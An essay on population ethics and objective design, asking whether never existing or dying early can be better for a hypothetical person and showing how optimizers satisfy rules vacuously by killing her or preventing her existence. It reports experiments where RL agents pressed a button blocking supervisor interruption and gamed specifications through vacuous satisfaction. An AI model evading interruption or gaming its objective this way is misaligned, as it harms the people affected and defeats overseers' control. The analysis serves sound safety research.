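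The most direct way to provide a bearer is Williamson's view that everything exists necessarily. Alice then exists in Never born, but she isn't a flesh-and-blood person there, or anything else concrete. Bennett (2006), in *Proxy "Actualism"*, explains a very similar view, which Bernard Linsky and Edward Zalta proposed. She compares the inhabitants of possible worlds, on their view, to the bulbs on an old scoreboard. The same bulbs are always there, and only the pattern of lit ones changes. On either view, when we say that Alice might never have existed, we mean that she might never have been concrete.

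Alice can therefore have properties in Never born even if serious actualism is true, but she may lack the ones that welfare requires. Linsky and Zalta take "Alice is essentially human" to mean that she is human in every world where she is concrete, so an unborn Alice need not be human or have a mind. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report that Williamson leaves open whether a merely possible person could have a level of welfare, but they doubt that she could. They think she could have at most a range of *merely possible* levels. In the example, Alice could have had 30, 24, 5 or −10, but this doesn't give her a welfare of zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz know of one philosopher, Richard Hare, who was prepared to say that being merely possible is worse for someone than having a life, a claim they call "seemingly preposterous".

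Persson tried to make this view more plausible with the case of an infant born without the capacity for consciousness. Nothing is good or bad for the infant, he argued, and yet its existence is worse for it than a good conscious life would have been. He thought the same is true of a being who never exists. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the infant is at least a living animal, with a body and a location. A merely possible being has neither, so the infant is a much better candidate for a neutral level of welfare.

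Bykvist and Campbell argue that the bare possibility of having a body and a mind does not give a merely possible being the capacity for them. There may be a possible world in which you jump to the moon, but you do not have the capacity to do it.

They also ask whether the merely possible being would be the person in question. They describe Tommy, a child whose life is utterly miserable. If being concrete is essential to Tommy, then no non-concrete thing is Tommy, and we can infer nothing about him from what is neutral for such a thing. Williamson, Linsky and Zalta would deny that being concrete is essential to him. But anyone who finds it obvious that a child could not have been a thing without a body or a location has a strong reason to reject the merely possible being as the bearer of zero welfare.

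Plantinga's essences do not provide an alternative, even though on his view the property of *being Alice* exists in Never born. Bennett points out that an essence is not the thing whose essence it is. In her example, the essence of an elf who might have existed does exist, but it could not itself have been an elf. Similarly, the property of being Alice could never have enjoyed or suffered anything.

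Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve propose a different account of possible people. In ordinary conversation, they say, a person is "the set of possible descriptions associated with the same identity" across all the situations we consider. We have no trouble discussing what would have happened if the Pope had married. They think it is only a small step from this to discussing the children that Admiral Nelson and Emma Hamilton would have had if he had survived Trafalgar. On their account, a child who never existed can still have the property of having a great life in the situation where he exists.

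Arrhenius and Rabinowicz take this to suggest that persons are abstract objects, and they reject it because abstract objects have no bodies, can't be happy or sad and can't make decisions. The objection seems fair against the claim that Alice *is* a set of descriptions, but it has less force if the set is only a way to keep track of whom we are discussing. Either way, the proposal does not imply that she has zero welfare where she does not exist. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that an abstract person would have a welfare level only in worlds where she is realised. We could write a level into her description for the other worlds, but it "need not be the zero level". Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't claim otherwise, since they use the set only to compare outcomes for Alice's sake.

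David Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours. On his view, "actual" works like "here" and refers to the speaker's world. If Never born is actual, people in it can truly say that Alice isn't actual, but she still lives and feels in some other world. She therefore plainly has a welfare level, unlike Alice on Williamson's view. But that is her level in the world where she lives, such as 30 in Full life. She isn't in Never born, so she has no level there. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that on Lewis's view Full life could be better for Alice than Never born even if Never born were actual, although they find it unclear where such a relation between worlds would hold.

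### Which lives score zero

Since Alice is not there to have zero welfare in Never born, the case for the rule depends on the zero that the evaluator enters for her. Entering zero makes sense only if zero on the scale stands for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding for the person who has it. A life above zero then counts as better for Alice than Never born, and a life below zero counts as worse.

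On many scales, zero has no special connection to nonexistence. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, explains that Broome measures welfare on an interval scale, where both the unit and the zero are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. If four lives score 10, 6, 5 and 3, the gap between the first two is twice the gap between the last two. But we can't say that the life at 10 is twice as good as the life at 5, or tell from the scale whether the life at 3 is worth living. Rabinowicz suggests putting the zero at the "personal neutral level", where a life is neither better nor worse for the person than nonexistence.

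There are other ways to find a natural zero. Broome, who rejects comparisons with nonexistence, starts from people who are already alive. According to Adler, Broome identifies a level at which it is neutral for a person to go on living, then defines a neutral life as one that stays at that level throughout. The zero for Alice's decades is defined similarly. Another candidate is the empty life that Broome found in Parfit, which he also calls a blank life.

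These methods can give different results. Rabinowicz notes that a blank life is at the personal neutral level only if it is exactly as good for a person as nonexistence. Carlson and Johansson observe that many people think a life spent entirely in a coma is bad. If those people are right, a blank life is worse than neutral, and an evaluator who uses it as the zero will give slightly positive scores to some lives that are worth avoiding.

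Anyone writing an objective about Alice can check whether the zero is in the right place by imagining a life that scores exactly zero, such as one whose five decades score 8, 8, 0, −8 and −8. Under the zero rule, a guardian who cares only about Alice should be indifferent between that life and Never born. If the guardian clearly prefers one of them for her sake, either the zero is in the wrong place or adding up decades is the wrong way to measure her life.

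There may also be no single right number for Never born. Rabinowicz allows that a range of lives might be neither better nor worse for a person than nonexistence. Suppose that for Alice the range runs from −3 to 5. Hard life, at 5, would then be no better for her than Never born, though the rule puts it 5 ahead. Choosing another number for Never born wouldn't fix this, since no single number can equal the different values of all the lives in the range.

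"Worth living" is ambiguous. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine a man whose life is mostly struggle and suffering, but who has treated others well and met his misfortunes with courage. He could reasonably be insulted to hear that his welfare is so low that his life is not worth living. They also imagine a villain who has had a comfortable life but repents at the end and thinks poorly of his own existence. Both men are judging their lives by moral or religious values as well as by their welfare. An objective about Alice's welfare needs a zero that marks where life stops being good *for her*, and she might reasonably think her life worthwhile even if it falls below that point.

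The zero rule doesn't work on a scale whose zero is at the bottom or in the middle. Suppose a questionnaire runs from 0, for the worst possible life, to 10, for the best. An evaluator who enters 0 for Never born ranks it as equal for Alice to the worst possible life and below every other miserable life. Now suppose a researcher sets zero at the middle of the range of lives people actually lead, and this is a total of 25 in Alice's units. Early death, at 24, then scores −1, so the zero rule ranks it below Never born, although Alice has thirty excellent years in it.

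## Whether ending her life should be judged like preventing it

A guardian looking after a living Alice can no longer bring about Never born, but can bring about Early death. Early death has two decades with no entry for her, and Never born has five. Someone who thinks Never born is no worse for Alice than Full life might be tempted to treat all these blanks alike and conclude that the two missing decades are no loss to her either.

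Serious actualism does not support that conclusion. Alice lives in Early death, so she can have properties there, including a lifetime welfare of 24. In Full life she has 30, so Early death is worse for her by 6. Broome's argument against comparisons with Never born does not apply here, because Alice would exist if Early death came about, so it could be worse for her. An anti-comparativist can therefore hold that killing her at thirty harms her but that never conceiving her would not have harmed her.

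### A loss at no particular time

This answer depends on judging her life as a whole. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it has not come while we exist, and we do not exist once it has come. Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, agrees that there is no time at which death harms its victim, but denies that death is therefore harmless. Cutting the last chapter of a book makes the book shorter without removing a word from the remaining pages. Similarly, Alice's life contains less good in Early death than in Full life, though none of the decades she lives through goes any worse.

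Broome distinguishes lifetime goodness, which is how good a whole life is, from temporal goodness, which is how good it is at a particular time. An objective about lifetime goodness can give Early death an ordinary score. An objective about temporal goodness, such as "keep Alice's welfare at 5 or more in every decade", again faces the problem of blanks, because she has no welfare level in the decades after her death. If blanks count as meeting the condition, killing her at thirty turns the two decades when her welfare would have been 3 from failures into successes.

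"Alice has no pain at forty" is true in Early death only as a denial that she is in pain at forty, so those blanks are not relief. Broome's example is Admiral Nelson, who lost his right arm in the attack on Santa Cruz de Tenerife and lived on without it. Nelson died at Trafalgar and had no left arm afterwards, but he did not lose his left arm there.

Bradley (2009), in *Well-being and death*, would assign Alice a welfare level of zero after her death rather than leave those years blank. He holds that death is bad for its victim at those later times when she would have been living well, which for Alice means between thirty and fifty. Luper (2009), in a review also called *Well-being and Death*, reports one of Bradley's arguments. Kris is about to be hit by an anvil, which will either kill him at once or leave him in a coma for ten years before he dies. It seems reasonable for Kris not to care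 which, and Bradley thinks this makes sense only if Kris has a welfare level of zero in both futures.

Luper replies that a stretch of time can be worth zero *to* Kris even if he has no level during it. The goods and evils he receives in those ten years add up to zero either way. This reply seems right, and it lets an evaluator enter 0 for Alice's two blank decades, much as for Never born, so her total stays at 24.

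### Why the average rewards an early death

Broome's list of theories of lifetime goodness includes the total and the average, which rank lives of equal length identically. Someone who tested an averaging rule only on fifty-year lives would therefore miss the problems that arise when the optimizer can affect how long Alice lives.

If her average over *n* decades is A, one more decade at welfare *g* changes it by (g − A)/(n + 1). At thirty her average is 8. A fourth decade at 3 brings it to 6.75, and a fifth at the same level brings it to 6. On this measure, any decade below her average makes her life worse, even if she would enjoy it and be glad to have it. A guardian who wants the highest average and foresees the decline therefore does best by killing her painlessly before it begins.

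The rule would let the guardian end her life even before she is thirty. Her first three decades all score 8, so her average is the same whether she dies at ten, twenty or thirty. If her first decade had gone slightly better than the others, the rule would rank death at ten best. The rule also goes wrong for bad lives. The miserable life averages −2 whether it lasts one decade or five, so the rule gives no reason to spare her the last four, and it would count a sixth decade at −1 as an improvement.

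One repair is to divide Alice's total by five decades in every outcome, however long she lives. Early death then scores 4.8 and Full life 6. But this is only the total in different units, and it no longer describes how well Alice fares while she is alive. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, gives the example of Rip, who has a wonderful childhood and a wonderful adulthood separated by a very long period of unconsciousness. If we count every unconscious moment as a zero, his average is very low, yet most of us would say that it was very high. Bramble concludes that Rip had no level of welfare in those years, and that the dead have none either. This is a good objection to using the repaired average to describe a life, but it doesn't matter to an author who wants only a ranking.

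Other theories that Broome lists also favour Early death. One judges a life by how good it is at the end. Another starts with the total, adds *b* times each improvement from one time to the next, and subtracts *b* times each decline. Full life has one decline, from 8 to 3, so it scores 30 − 5*b*, which is less than Early death's 24 when *b* is above 1.2.

| Rule for a whole life | Full life | Early death | Ranked higher |
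|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 24 | Full life |
| Average per decade lived | 6 | 8 | Early death |
| Last decade | 3 | 8 | Early death |
| Best decade | 8 | 8 | tie |
| Total with improvements, b = 2 | 20 | 24 | Early death |

Many people like the idea that a life should not end in decline. It is harmless in a eulogy, but it is dangerous as an instruction to someone who controls when a person dies, because they could follow it by killing her before she declines.

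The total, like the zero rule, needs a correctly placed zero. Suppose a designer mistakenly sets zero at a true welfare of 4. Alice's last two decades then score −1 each, and Full life totals 10 against 12 for Early death, so ranking by total also favors killing her. Moving the zero changes both averages by the same amount, so Early death has the higher average wherever the zero is.

### What death takes from her

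On the deprivation account, death is bad for a person because it takes away good life she would otherwise have had. If we measure Alice's life by its total value, death at thirty lowers that total by 6, and death at ten would lower it by 22. An early death in the Miserable life would be good for her.

A guardian choosing between plans does not need to count this harm separately. Broome notes that in practice we need only score the lives each option might lead to and weight the scores by their probabilities. The difference between 30 and 24 already accounts for the loss of 6.

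Adding a separate entry for the harm of death can lead to bad choices. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *saving lives vs creating lives*, imagines a child who will die now unless we save it. If we do, it will live two more decades and then die of an illness that deprives it of another five decades. The later death is worse because it takes away more, yet of course we should save the child. A guardian told to minimise the harm that death does to Alice would let her die here. A planner with the same instruction, acting before her conception, would choose Never born, where she has no death at all.

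On the deprivation account, the earlier a person dies, the more good life she loses, so death should be worse for a day-old infant than for a fifteen-year-old. McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, thinks most of us don't believe this. He proposes giving less weight to a lost good the more weakly the victim is connected, through memories, intentions and lasting desires, to the later self who would have enjoyed it. He also counts the loss as greater if she wanted the good, or if her earlier efforts were only worth making for the sake of it.

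Suppose the discount counts only a tenth of what a newborn Alice stands to lose. If she died at birth, she would lose 30, but the loss would count as 3. That is less than the 6 she would lose by dying at thirty, if we apply no discount at that age. These weights measure how strong her interest in surviving is at a given moment. They don't change how good her life would be, so a planner comparing whole lives should still give Full life its 30.

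The harm to the victim may not fully explain why killing is wrong. In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan (1995) describes soldiers who shoot two villagers, one aged twenty and the other ninety. The younger victim loses far more, but the killings seem equally wrong. If Alice's last two decades had been worth zero, her total would be 24 whether or not she lived through them, and a guardian who cared only about the total would be indifferent to killing her. An author who objects to that has to forbid the killing separately, since no welfare score will rule it out.

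### Her preferences after she dies

Some authors would rather have the guardian satisfy Alice's preferences than measure her welfare. Suppose that at thirty she wants to finish a novel. If the guardian kills her, it is unclear whether her death frustrates that wish or merely removes it.

McMahan answers that death removes the wish, and that this can be bad in much the same way as frustrating it. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A *conditional* desire, such as the desire to scratch an itch, gives a person no reason to go on living, and she would be just as content if the itch went away. A *categorical* desire, such as the wish to finish a novel might be, does give her a reason to live. It is enough that a conditional desire is not frustrated, but a categorical desire has to be satisfied. If a drug erased Alice's ambition while she lived on, that would not be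 a fair substitute for finishing the book, unless she had wanted to be rid of the ambition. McMahan argues that if erasing the desire is bad when she survives, it should also be bad when she dies.

Broome's comparison of whole lives also answers the Epicurean objection that Alice still exists to be worse off in the drug case but not after her death, since this is a form of the general puzzle about death. A life in which she finishes the novel can satisfy more of her desires than one that ends when she has reached chapter six.

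That answer helps only if the objective counts preferences across her whole life. Suppose that by thirty Alice has formed ten categorical desires and fulfilled six of them. In Full life, she fulfils three more and fails at the last one. She also forms five new desires after thirty, of which she fulfils four and fails at one. Here are three ways to score the outcomes, with Never born included for comparison.

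| Scoring rule | Full life | Early death | Never born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires frustrated while she still has them (fewer is better) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Desires she ever has that go unfulfilled (fewer is better) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Desires she ever has and fulfils (more is better) | 13 | 6 | 0 |

In the top row, death clears the list, so a guardian who used that rule would have a reason to kill her. In the middle row, the four desires she leaves behind count as failures. This protects her once she is alive, but nothing scores better than never having desires. Full life ranks first only in the bottom row.

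Philosophers also disagree about whether a desire still counts once nobody has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Parfit's view that satisfying desires we no longer have does not affect our well-being. On this view, a friend who finished Alice's novel after her death would not benefit her, because all her desires would be in the past. Her death could still be bad for her, because in Full life she would still have wanted the book when she finished it.

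All this concerns desires that Alice already has, but much of what people lose by dying is something they do not yet desire. Bramble's example is Luna, who died before developing what would have been a deep love of poetry. McMahan mentions people who agree to become parents only to please a partner, then find that the child matters more to them than anything else. He adds that a teenager may care little about the things that would fill her middle age. Infants can't want anything beyond the next few moments. When Alice was young, a guardian who consulted only her current preferences would have missed most of what she had to lose.

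The obvious remedy is to count future desires too, as the bottom row does. McMahan points out that never existing then normally comes out worse than dying, which he finds clearly counterintuitive. In the table, Early death leaves Alice with seven fewer fulfilled desires, and Never born with thirteen fewer. We could count future desires only for people who exist, but he thinks it would then be simpler to say that death deprives them of future goods.

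Counting fulfilled desires also gives the guardian a reason to create new desires just to fulfill them. Parfit imagined a drug that does nothing except make a person want another dose, in a world where the supply never runs out. Every injection satisfies a strong desire, so a daily habit would raise the score. McMahan would give no credit for satisfying conditional desires, such as the craving for a dose, but would still count frustrating them as bad. The distinction is sensible, but a program would have to tell which of Alice's desires are cravings and which are reasons to live.

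### Failing to create her

Pummer thinks that a failure to create someone can be a loss of the same kind as a death. He compares two nearly identical beings, one that just qualifies as a person and one that falls just short. The comparison relies on the view that whether a being is a person depends on other facts about it, such as how far it has certain psychological capacities, and that these facts come in degrees. To avoid a jump in loss between the two cases, Pummer concludes that never existing is worse for Lucy, the person the second being would have become, than the life she could have had.

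One might reply that the line is not sharp, and that it is indeterminate whether some beings are persons. Pummer answers that it would then be indeterminate whether two almost identical events differ enormously in value, which he finds about as hard to believe. If the loss instead grows gradually as the being comes closer to personhood, Lucy already suffers some of it, so this view does not help the anti-comparativist either.

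Even if the argument works, it concerns only deaths at the very start of a person's existence. At thirty, Alice has friends, memories and a half-written novel, all of which an Alice who was never conceived would lack. The two cases differ greatly in every respect, so the argument doesn't imply that killing her at thirty is like never conceiving her. McMahan's discount also gives a reason for the common view, which Nebel reports, that very early deaths are not so bad for those who die. Pummer holds that being deprived of good life makes death worse even for someone weakly connected to her future self.

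The usual reply to Pummer's conclusion is that death has a victim, whereas failing to create someone does not. McMahan (2013) writes in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* that people who never exist "cannot be victims of misfortune". Chappell agrees that failing to create someone wrongs nobody. He thinks we have impersonal reasons to add good lives to the world, and a further reason to save someone who already exists, for her own sake. Comparativists like Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can also accept this reply, since on their view Never born would not be worse for Alice if it came about.

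The reply explains a judgement that McMahan expects everyone to share. If we can either create a person who will live to sixty or save a twenty-year-old who will then live to eighty, we should save the twenty-year-old, though each option adds sixty good years. But anyone who sees some reason to create people has to say how much weaker it is than the reason to save them. Creating someone who will live for eighty years comes out better than saving someone who will live for two more if a created year counts for more than a fortieth of a saved one. Asked for a figure, Chappell said he would be most comfortable with creation counting for around half as much as saving, and could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

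A commenter on Chappell's essay offered a harder case. One woman wants a child, and we can instantly create an infant for her in an artificial womb. Another has just given birth to an infant who will die painlessly unless we intervene. The results for the women and the children are the same, and the commenter had little or no preference between the two acts. Chappell replied that we may be equally thankful for either afterwards, but that beforehand we have somewhat more reason to help the child who already exists.

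McMahan discusses a similar choice, between creating someone who will live for eighty years and saving someone who has just begun to exist and will then live equally long. He admits that the two may seem almost equally important. He thinks this is because the new being has hardly any psychological connection to its future, so saving it matters much less than saving an adult.

This pair of cases could settle the point, because the same life is missing in both and neither involves much psychology. The main remaining difference is that one case has a victim. If saving the new being still seems far more important than creating one, then having a victim matters in itself, which counts against Pummer's conclusion. If the two seem nearly equal, the bare fact that someone exists adds little, and killing Alice at thirty is so much worse than never conceiving her because of her connection to the two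 decades ahead and what she wanted from them. People judge such cases differently, as the exchange between Chappell and the commenter shows. An argument that every loss needs a loser could decide the matter without these judgements, but the best-known one, Broome's, relies on the disputed step from "worse for her" to "would have been worse for her".

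## What an optimizer does when her absence satisfies the objective or leaves it silent

An optimizer acts on its rule even if these disputes remain unsettled. It compares the available plans and picks one that scores at least as well as the rest. An author can therefore find out what a rule permits by working through the five outcomes for a choice made before Alice's parents have conceived her. The table does this for seven rules, assuming each plan is certain to lead to its outcome. The ranking with gaps uses total welfare, and "least suffering" adds up how far Alice's decades fall below zero.

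| Rule | Full life | Early death | Hard life | Miserable life | Never born | Permitted if all five are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Alice lives, no decade falls below 5 | fails | passes | fails | fails | passes | Early death, Never born |
| Alice lives, and no decade falls below 5 | fails | passes | fails | fails | fails | Early death |
| Alice lives | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails | any life |
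| Ranking with gaps | best life | second | third | fourth | gap with every life | Full life, Never born |
| Zero rule on totals | 30 | 24 | 5 | −10 | 0 | Full life |
| Guardian angel | first | second | third | fifth | fourth | Full life |
| Least suffering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | all but Miserable life |

### Adding an existence clause

An author who wants Alice to live comfortably might write a rule that if Alice lives, every decade of her life must score at least 5. Full life fails because its last two decades score 3, although both are worth having. Early death passes because all three of her decades score 8, and Never born passes vacuously because she never lives. A planner acting before her conception may prevent her from existing, or create her and end her life at thirty, but may not give her Full life. If Alice is already thirty and the decline is coming, the guardian can satisfy the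 rule only by killing her.

Changing the rule to "Alice lives, and no decade falls below 5" excludes Never born but still allows Early death, in which Alice lives and no decade falls below 5. Early death is now the only outcome that passes, so a planner who could previously have satisfied the rule without a victim, by never creating Alice, now has to create her and then kill her.

The author could also require Alice to live through all five decades. Then no outcome passes, and an optimizer that only distinguishes passing from failing treats all five outcomes alike. Counting the decades that reach the floor doesn't help much, because a decade at 3 counts no more than a decade in which she is dead, and Full life and Early death have three each. Lowering the floor to 3 would let Full life pass, but a life that dipped to 2 would have the same problem.

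"Alice lives", with no floor, ranks Miserable life above Never born and treats the four lives as equal. It also doesn't protect her once she exists, because it is already satisfied and her dying at thirty can't change that. A clause requiring her to stay alive for fifty years would protect her, but it would also require keeping her alive through any amount of misery. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated some conditions, such as relying on a feeding tube to live, as worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, and comparing them with death rather than with never having existed. The survey therefore counts more directly against the clause that requires keeping Alice alive than against the one that requires creating her.

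In related work on reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, *medR* (2026) warns that simply maximizing survival in intensive care may move a patient away from wellbeing. A policy trained only on whether patients survived had the lowest return on both the sepsis and ventilation tasks. But *medR* attributes this mostly to noise. Robust patients survive poor treatment and very sick ones die despite good treatment, so survival is a poor guide to which treatments worked. That problem would arise even if survival were all that mattered, so the result is weak evidence that such a policy would keep people alive in misery.

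### How medical scores handle death

A version of vacuous satisfaction occurs in clinical trials. If a trial measures whether patients require a ventilator, a patient who dies before requiring one looks like a success. *Treatment estimands in clinical trials of patients hospitalised for COVID-19* recommends redefining the bad outcome as "requirement for a ventilator or death". Death then no longer counts as a success, but an improvement could come from fewer patients requiring ventilators or from fewer deaths. The measure is harder to fix when it counts days in hospital. If statisticians assign 28 days to everyone who dies, a two-day difference between the groups no longer means two days in hospital.

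Counting good days instead can give death the same score as a long hospital stay. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients*, a study of pneumonia, counted the days that patients spent alive and out of hospital within 28 days of admission. Patients who died during their stay scored 0, and so did those who stayed for 28 days or more. An optimizer that maximized this score would gain nothing by saving a patient who would then need a month in hospital.

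Another approach keeps the original measure and adds a penalty for death. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares a policy trained only to minimize pain with one trained to minimize both pain and mortality, weighting mortality ten times as heavily. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because an optimizer can still violate an exclusion when other gains outweigh the penalty.

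Suppose the optimizer minimizes the number of Alice's decades below 5, plus a penalty K if she never lives. Early death scores 0, Full life 2, and Hard life and Miserable life 5 each. With K at 3, Never born ranks below Full life but above Hard life. With K at 6, it ranks below both Hard life and Miserable life. No value of K puts it between those two, because they score the same, and Early death comes first whatever K is. An absolute requirement that Alice live could not be traded away, but it would rank even the worst life above Never born, so the advice suits a list of forbidden treatments better than an existence clause.

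### Making the if-part false

Engineers have studied the same failure in reactive synthesis, which automatically builds a controller from a specification. The specification usually has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system meets its guarantee". In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare such a specification to a coach's promise to the owners that the team will win provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

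The promise can be written as a table of payoffs in which the coach gets 0 for losing with an uninjured team and 1 in every other case. One repair raises the payoff for winning to 2, whether or not anyone gets injured. This gives the coach a reason to try to win, but losing with an injured player still pays 1 and losing with an uninjured team pays 0. A coach who is about to lose therefore still has a reason to injure a player.

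The repair has a similar effect on Alice's rule. If the assumption is that she lives and the guarantee is that she has a life with no decade below 5, then Early death scores 2, Never born 1 and Full life 0. A planner who can give her a life that meets the guarantee will now do so, but one who can choose only between Full life and Never born will still prevent her from existing.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce strategies that satisfy a conditional requirement by making its condition false. In their example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a small maze with a narrow middle that both have to pass through. Each has two corners to keep visiting, and the specification requires the robot to keep visiting its corners if the obstacle keeps visiting its own. A tool called slugs produced a strategy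 in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move away, then parks permanently in one of the obstacle's corners. The obstacle can no longer visit both of its corners, so the specification no longer requires the robot to keep visiting its own.

Their repair requires that, at every point, the obstacle could still complete its rounds. This is a condition on the robot's strategy, and they show that no condition on single histories can replace it. The distinction matters for Alice too. In one history her parents decide against having children, and in another the guardian secretly makes conception impossible. Both histories have the outcome Never born, so a rule that scores only the five outcomes has to score them equally. A rule about strategies could forbid the guardian's interference and leave the parents free to decide.

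Suppose we extend this idea and require the guardian to leave Alice able to live for five decades, with a floor of 5 for each decade if she does. None of the long lives in the example meets the floor in every decade, so no plan qualifies. An optimizer that reported this would be more useful to the author than one that returned a plan to kill Alice.

### Choosing across a gap

On the anti-comparativist ranking, Never born is neither better nor worse for Alice than any of her lives. A common choice rule for such rankings permits any option that no other available option beats. If all five outcomes are available, Full life beats the other three lives, so only Full life and Never born are permissible. If the planner can choose only between Never born and Miserable life, both are permissible.

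The planner then has to choose by some other goal. Suppose that it picks the cheapest permissible option. If preventing Alice's existence costs a dollar less than giving her the Full life, the planner chooses Never born. If a subsidy makes Miserable life a dollar cheaper than Never born, the planner creates a miserable Alice. Yet the same planner would not take away the last two decades of Alice's life to save any amount of money, because her ranking places Full life above Early death without regard to cost.

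Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, trained agents in a grid where pressing a button prevents a supervisor from interrupting them. When the reward covered only the task, the agents pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs. When the reward came from a rule against pressing it, they avoided it in all 50. Leaving the button out of the reward didn't make the agents neutral about it in practice, because pressing it made the task easier.

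Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, recommends objectives with gaps for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people. He lists several things that a system could do when it reaches a gap, and concedes that none is ideal:

- **Do nothing.** If Alice's conception depends on the planner, doing nothing leads to Never born, which is one of the options in question.
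- **Choose at random.** This gives Miserable life an even chance against Never born.
- **Search for a clearly better option.** No life, however good, beats Never born on this ranking.
- **Treat the options as equally good.** Full life and Miserable life would then each tie with Never born, and so with each other.
- **Do research to break the tie.** This could help if the gap reflects ignorance, but anti-comparativists think there is no hidden fact about which outcome is better for her.
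- **Ask for human supervision.** The supervisor has the same ranking for Alice and has to bring in some other consideration.

Asking a supervisor seems the best of these, because a person then takes responsibility for the other consideration, but it doesn't fill the gap in Alice's ranking.

Gaps also cause trouble when choices come one after another. A planner who intends to choose Full life for Alice is permitted to switch to Never born and, if Full life then becomes unavailable, to switch again to Miserable life. Each switch obeys the rule, but together they replace her best life with her worst. The planner could block the second switch by refusing any option that is worse than one already given up. But then whether a planner may choose Miserable life over Never born would depend on what that planner had turned down earlier.

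Adler's example of Henry, Jane and Sally produced a circle, in which y was better than x, z was better than y and x was better than z. Eckersley also proved that at least two comparisons in any such circle have to become gaps. If we declare only x and z incomparable, the other two comparisons still imply that z is better than x. In Adler's example, the natural candidates are the two comparisons between x, which lacks Jane, and the outcomes that contain her. But then no outcome is better than x or z, so a planner may still choose x, the outcome without Jane.

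### Where the zero rule and the guardian angel differ

The zero rule and the guardian angel rank all five outcomes in the same order. A planner who knows exactly where each plan leads will therefore make the same choices with either, even though supporters of the two disagree about whether absence should be given a number.

Under risk, the planner needs the distances between outcomes as well as their order. If a plan leads either to Full life or to Miserable life, the zero rule ranks it above Never born when the chance of Full life is more than 1/4. If Miserable life scored −300 instead of −10, the angel's order would be the same, but the chance of Full life would have to be more than 10/11.

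They can also differ in standpoint. The zero still applies if Never born comes about, but on the variantist view the angel's ranking applies there only if the author has fixed it in advance.

### The world destruction argument

Least suffering permits Never born alongside three of Alice's lives, but only because the example scores whole decades. If we scored days, a single toothache would rank Full life below Never born. The same reasoning applied to everyone gives the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should minimize total suffering. If someone could kill every sentient being painlessly, no alternative would leave less suffering. An empty world meets this standard the same way Never born meets the floor of 5, by containing nobody who could fall short of it.

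In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. In one form of the argument, the world has become a paradise whose future contains only some mild and brief suffering, yet negative utilitarianism still implies that it would be right to kill everyone in it.

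Knutsson replies that this is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness and maximizes the result. It also favours killing everyone painlessly if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. Even in a paradise without suffering, it favours killing everyone if slightly happier beings would replace them.

Suppose the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and a replacement population would have 300 and 50. Traditional utilitarianism favours the replacement, because the balance rises from 90 to 250. Negative utilitarianism opposes it, because suffering rises from 10 to 50, but would favour killing everyone and replacing nobody. Knutsson thinks killing to prevent harm is generally less objectionable than killing to create more happiness.

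Defenders of either theory can answer that killing everyone would be unlikely to have the best results in practice. For example, sentient life might evolve again, and no people would be left to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Knutsson finds that such considerations point in both directions and don't clearly favour either theory.

His reply succeeds as a comparison, but the theories fail for different reasons. Traditional utilitarianism gives an empty world a score of zero and any happy population a higher one, so replacements must live well to beat an empty world, but the total doesn't depend on who is happy. A zero rule about Alice alone avoids replacement, since nobody else's happiness adds to her total. But it still favours ending her life whenever the rest of it would total less than zero, whether or not she agrees. Knowing that the rival rules also permit killing everyone is little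 comfort to an author who has to give some rule to a powerful optimizer.

In a 2022 draft, Johan Gustafsson accepted that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism, and looked for new ones that don't. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, argues in its *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* that his new objections have counterparts too, and that the counterparts are worse. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) instead revises negative utilitarianism by basing value on needs rather than on pleasure and pain. But an empty world contains no frustrated needs either, so it would still score perfectly under a rule that merely counted them. The revision therefore has to rely on more than a new list of what is bad.

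### What optimizers have done

The entries in the table are deduced from the wording of each rule and the numbers for each life, so no experiment could overturn them. They show which plans a rule permits, but only evidence about real systems can show how often an optimizer finds a plan that passes vacuously and prefers it to the others.

Bacchiani tested this in his main experiment on FrozenLake, a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. He added a rule that if the agent ever visits a certain square, it must later visit a "reset" square. One eight-move route visits both squares. Another eight-move route avoids the first square, so the duty to reset never arises. Both routes score the same on ordinary measures of success.

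In 44 of 50 training runs, agents rewarded only at the end, for satisfying the whole specification, relied on vacuous satisfaction more than comparable agents did. In another 50 runs, agents that were also rewarded for progress towards satisfying the specification relied on vacuous satisfaction less than comparable agents on average. In a separate taxi task, every learned policy avoided the condition that would have triggered a maintenance visit. So learners do settle on vacuous solutions, and reward design can make this more or less common even when it doesn't change which solutions are best.

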